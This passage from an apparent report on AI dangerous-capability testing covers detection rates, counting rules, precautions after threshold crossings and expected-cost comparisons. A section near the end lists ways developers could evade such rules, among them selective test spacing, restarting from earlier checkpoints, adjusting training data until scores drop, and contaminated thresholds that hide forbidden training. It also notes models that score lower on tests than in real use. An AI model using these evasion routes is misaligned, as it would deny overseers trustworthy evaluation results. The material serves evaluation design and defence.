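In one example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and danger rises by one unit per step. With a high detection rate (r = 2), the average lag between crossing the threshold and detection is 0.5 steps. With a rate a quarter as high (r = 0.5), the average lag is 1.5 steps, and the chance that the tests never detect the crossing is just under 10%.

Bova and colleagues then reduce the detection rate to 0.1 for every level above 6, as might happen if evaluators lacked the money for harder tests. The chance of never detecting the crossing rises to about 10% for the better set of tests and 40% for the weaker one. Tests well above the threshold matter because they can catch a crossing that the tests near it missed. If the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested range, the chance of a miss exceeds 80%.

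Based on the model, Bova and colleagues also recommend dividing a limited budget between tests just beyond the current estimate and tests around a distant threshold. Evaluators who test only just beyond the current estimate fall further behind if danger grows faster than they expect, because each new estimate builds on the last. Those who test only around a distant threshold don't see the capability approaching and may not prepare for it. The researchers also expect competition between companies to reduce investment in new tests, so that the estimates look accurate for a while and then suddenly fall behind.

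Bova and colleagues' model can't be used to choose a run length, because it assumes that tests never give false positives. Under that assumption, one success proves the capability, and waiting for a second would only cause delay. Bova and colleagues accept that false positives are plausible in practice and suggest adding them in later work. The model also assumes that capabilities never disappear.

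Their emphasis on detection rates does carry over to counting rules. With k=3, raising the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.8 shortens the average wait from 14 checkpoints to 4.8, while keeping the rate at 0.5 and reducing k to 2 shortens it only to 6. In this case, spending on elicitation shortens the wait more than reducing k does, without the extra false alarms that a smaller k would bring.

### Precautions first, declaration later

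A two-stage rule separates the first response from the formal declaration. After the first crossing, the developer starts a retest and takes precautions that are easy to reverse, such as restricting access to the checkpoint and isolating it from the internet. The developer declares that the capability has emerged only if a retest or further crossings confirm it. OpenAI handled Astra in roughly this order, although it had no counting rule.

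Banks face a similar choice when they suspect credit-card fraud. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues, 2019) compares blocking the card with telephoning the customer. Blocking takes little work, but an unnecessary block may drive the customer to another bank. A call takes more work but does less harm if the suspicion is wrong. The bank should therefore call when fraud is possible and block the card only when fraud is nearly certain.

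The developer also needs a rule for lifting the precautions. Adnan describes factory alarms that clear only after several consecutive readings back in the normal range. Suppose the developer lifts the precautions after two consecutive scores below 50, and no retest settles the matter sooner. In the worked example, the precautions begin at checkpoint 3 and end at checkpoint 5. They return at checkpoint 6 and stay in force despite the single low score at checkpoint 8. The third consecutive crossing leads to a declaration at checkpoint 11, as late as before, but precautions already cover checkpoints 6 to 10.

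The first stage can use a signal that takes less work to obtain than a full capability test. For example, the monitor for emergent misalignment that Nghiem and colleagues built needs only 115 neutral prompts per checkpoint. All five of its false flags came from training runs that later became dangerous, so even these would have been useful warnings. But the monitor doesn't transfer reliably to other models. One version, applied to a larger Qwen model without recalibration, missed every dangerous checkpoint. A developer who relies on this kind of first stage should therefore run the full test occasionally even when there has been no alert.

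Critics of a two-stage rule can object that repeated precautions are burdensome and that staff will learn to ignore them. The calculations partly support this objection. With a false-crossing rate of 5%, a harmless model will trigger precautions an average of twice per test over 40 checkpoints, or 20 times across ten tests. If the tests are independent and precautions end only after two consecutive low scores on all ten tests, precautions will be in force about 64% of the time.

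The chance of at least one false alarm, the measure used to compare run lengths, doesn't capture this cost. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) makes the general point that when monitoring restarts after each alarm, the time to the first false alarm no longer fully describes the error. It proposes limiting the rate of false alarms instead. Kimpson reports the number of false alarms per hour and the share of time spent in alarm. A developer would need both figures to estimate the cost of precautions.

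Excessive alarms have contributed to serious accidents. Adnan describes the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, where two operators faced 275 alarms in the ten minutes before the explosion. The designers had given 87% of the alarms high priority, so the operators couldn't pick out the critical ones. Twenty alerts over a training run are much easier to handle, since the staff have days to examine each one. The more likely danger is that they start to assume the next alert is false too. Bova and colleagues list this among the barriers to effective testing. A company under deadline pressure may dismiss early warnings as false positives and then put its effort into justifying the dismissal.

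Retests help with both problems. If a retest on new items clears 95% of the 20 false crossings, only one remains, and the precautions for the others can end when the retest does. If precautions would still be in force most of the time, the developer might as well make the least burdensome ones permanent. Isolating every checkpoint, for example, doesn't depend on anyone taking an alert seriously.

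### Choosing k by expected cost

The number of crossings to require depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose three scenarios are equally likely. In the first, the model never acquires the capability, but the developer may falsely declare that it has at some point in 40 checkpoints. In the second, the model acquires the capability and keeps it, so the harm comes from the delay in declaring it. In the third, the capability lasts for four checkpoints and then disappears, and the developer may miss it.

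The probabilities come from the earlier calculations, with a false-crossing rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%. The costs are invented. A false alarm costs 10, each checkpoint until a correct declaration costs 1, and a missed transient capability costs 100:

| Source of cost | k=1 | k=2 | k=3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm (87%, 9% or 0.5%, times 10) | 8.7 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Waiting (1.25, 2.81 or 4.77 checkpoints, times 1) | 1.3 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
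| Missed transient (0.2%, 10.4% or 38.6%, times 100) | 0.2 | 10.4 | 38.6 |
| Total | about 10 | about 14 | about 43 |
| Total if a missed transient costs only 10 | about 10 | about 5 | about 9 |

Using the detection delay instead of the wait would lower each total by one and leave the ranking unchanged. The average per training run is a third of each total, because only one of the three scenarios occurs in each run.

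The best choice is k=1 when the loss from missing a transient capability is 100, and k=2 when it is 10. The two rules do equally well at a loss of about 61. The probability of each scenario matters as much as its loss. If the loss from a miss is 100 but transient capabilities are only a tenth as likely as each of the other scenarios, the result is the same as with a loss of 10.

With these figures, k=3 never gives the lowest loss as long as the loss from a false alarm is 10. Even if missed transients carry no loss, k=2 is best because it is faster and already avoids most false alarms. If the loss from a missed transient is 10, the loss from a false alarm would have to be about 57 for k=3 to be the best choice. That might be realistic if a declaration halts a large training run, but not if it only leads to more tests.

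The ranking depends heavily on the assumption that false crossings are independent. In the earlier example of clustered crossings, the chances of a false alarm were 49%, 37% and 27%. If the other figures stay the same and a missed transient is assigned a loss of 10, the totals become about 6, 8 and 11, and k=1 again has the lowest total. A developer who doesn't know how strongly the errors cluster therefore can't rely on the advantage of k=2.

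The same method can compare other kinds of rule. A three-of-four rule has a total loss of about 22 when a miss counts as 100 and 6 when it counts as 10, so it falls between k=2 and k=3 in both cases. Suppose a retest of every crossing clears 95% of the false ones and confirms 95% of the real ones. The total loss is then about 3 when a miss counts as 100 and 2 when it counts as 10, not counting the retests. If each retest adds 1, the totals rise to about 7 and 6. Retesting then still has the lowest loss when a miss counts as 100, but a slightly higher loss than k=2 when it counts as 10. These figures assume that the retest doesn't share the first test's errors.

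With enough past cases, a developer could choose the threshold and the run length together. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues do this for business processes such as loan applications and unemployment benefits. They consider the cost of intervening, the harm from a bad outcome, the share of that harm an intervention can still prevent, and the cost of compensating for an unnecessary intervention. They choose the threshold and the number of consecutive warnings, from one to seven, that would have cost least in past cases, then test that choice on later cases. They report that waiting for several warnings reduced costs.

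Their records covered tens of thousands of cases, whereas a developer may have only a handful of comparable training runs. A simulation can still show how steep the trade-off is between false alarms and missed changes. In *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026), raising the threshold and requiring more consecutive crossings reduced the share of simulated networks with a false alarm from 90% to 10%. But the strictest rule missed 18 of 40 real changes, while the loosest missed none.

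### How developers could get round the rule

A developer can weaken a counting rule while still following it, sometimes unintentionally. The simplest way is to change how the tests are spaced. If the developer in the worked example tests only the even-numbered checkpoints, the scores are 38, 44, 55, 47, 61 and 66. The last two are crossings, but there is never a run of three, so training ends without a declaration. If the developer tests only the odd-numbered checkpoints, the scores are 31, 52, 49, 57, 58 and 63, and the last three crossings trigger a declaration at checkpoint 11. A developer who can choose when to test next after seeing each score has considerable influence over the outcome.

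Restarting from an earlier checkpoint is even more effective. After the crossings at checkpoints 9 and 10, the developer could return to checkpoint 8 and resume training. If the counter also resets to zero, the developer can do this whenever the count reaches two and never has to declare anything. Developers often have good technical reasons to restart, so a ban would be impractical. But the crossings at the abandoned checkpoints should stay in the record, and the count should continue on the new branch. The abandoned checkpoints also need protection for as long as they exist.

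The developer may also change the training data. In its comments on OpenAI's first framework, SaferAI describes a "naive method" in which a developer who hits a threshold goes back to the last checkpoint and adjusts the data until the model no longer hits it. Such late changes may affect the model only superficially. Repeating them also favours training methods that produce low test scores, whether or not the model has become less capable. The developer could end up with a model that does worse on the tests than in real use. It could also end up with a model just below the threshold in every area, which SaferAI thinks could be more dangerous than one that exceeds a single threshold.

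Removing dangerous material from the training data may still be the right response to a crossing. The developer then has to show that the removal worked, using tests that played no part in deciding what to remove. SaferAI prefers forecasting dangerous capabilities from smaller models, so the developer can choose the data before the main training run starts. It also suggests methods that make a trained model unlearn specific abilities, but accepts that both approaches need more research.

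A threshold can also be wrong from the start if the data used to set it include what it is meant to detect. Kimpson set an alarm threshold using recordings of permitted work, then tested what happens if forbidden training takes place during those recordings. Adding 18 windows of training to 340 legitimate ones completely hid one kind of forbidden training, and the monitor gave no sign of the failure. A developer who sets a threshold using models that supposedly lack a capability has the same problem if some of them have it.

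One safeguard is to test a model that certainly has the capability, such as one trained on the task, and confirm that it crosses the threshold. This doesn't catch every error. Kimpson's contaminated monitor still detected more than 99% of ordinary training but missed disguised training, so the test should use a model whose capability is also hard to detect.

Finally, a developer can choose the rule after seeing the scores. Allowing alternatives such as averages and cumulative sums gives the developer more options to pick from than varying k alone. Each is defensible, so an outsider couldn't tell from the result whether the developer chose it for good reasons.

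### What to fix in advance

To close these gaps, the developer has to write down more than a threshold and a value of k before the first test:

- the test items, the grading method and the elicitation, including what changes in a retest
- the threshold, the models used to set it, and a model known to have the capability that must cross it
- the testing schedule in training compute, with extra tests after a crossing allowed but no scheduled test skipped
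- the rule itself, with its run length, window or alarm level
- how to treat failed tests, restarts, abandoned branches and changes to the training data
- which precautions follow the first crossing, and what result is needed to lift them
- who may dismiss a crossing as false, and on what evidence

Bova and colleagues recommend that evaluators register new tests in advance, along with the results they would expect if their current estimate of danger is right and the results they would expect if it is too low. This makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

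Developers will still have to change some of these settings, because tests turn out to be faulty and elicitation improves. A change is least open to abuse if the developer applies it to earlier checkpoints as well as later ones. Since the checkpoints are saved, the developer can retest the earlier ones with the new method, recalculate the count under both the old and the new settings, and keep the precautions in place until the two counts agree or someone outside the training team approves the difference.
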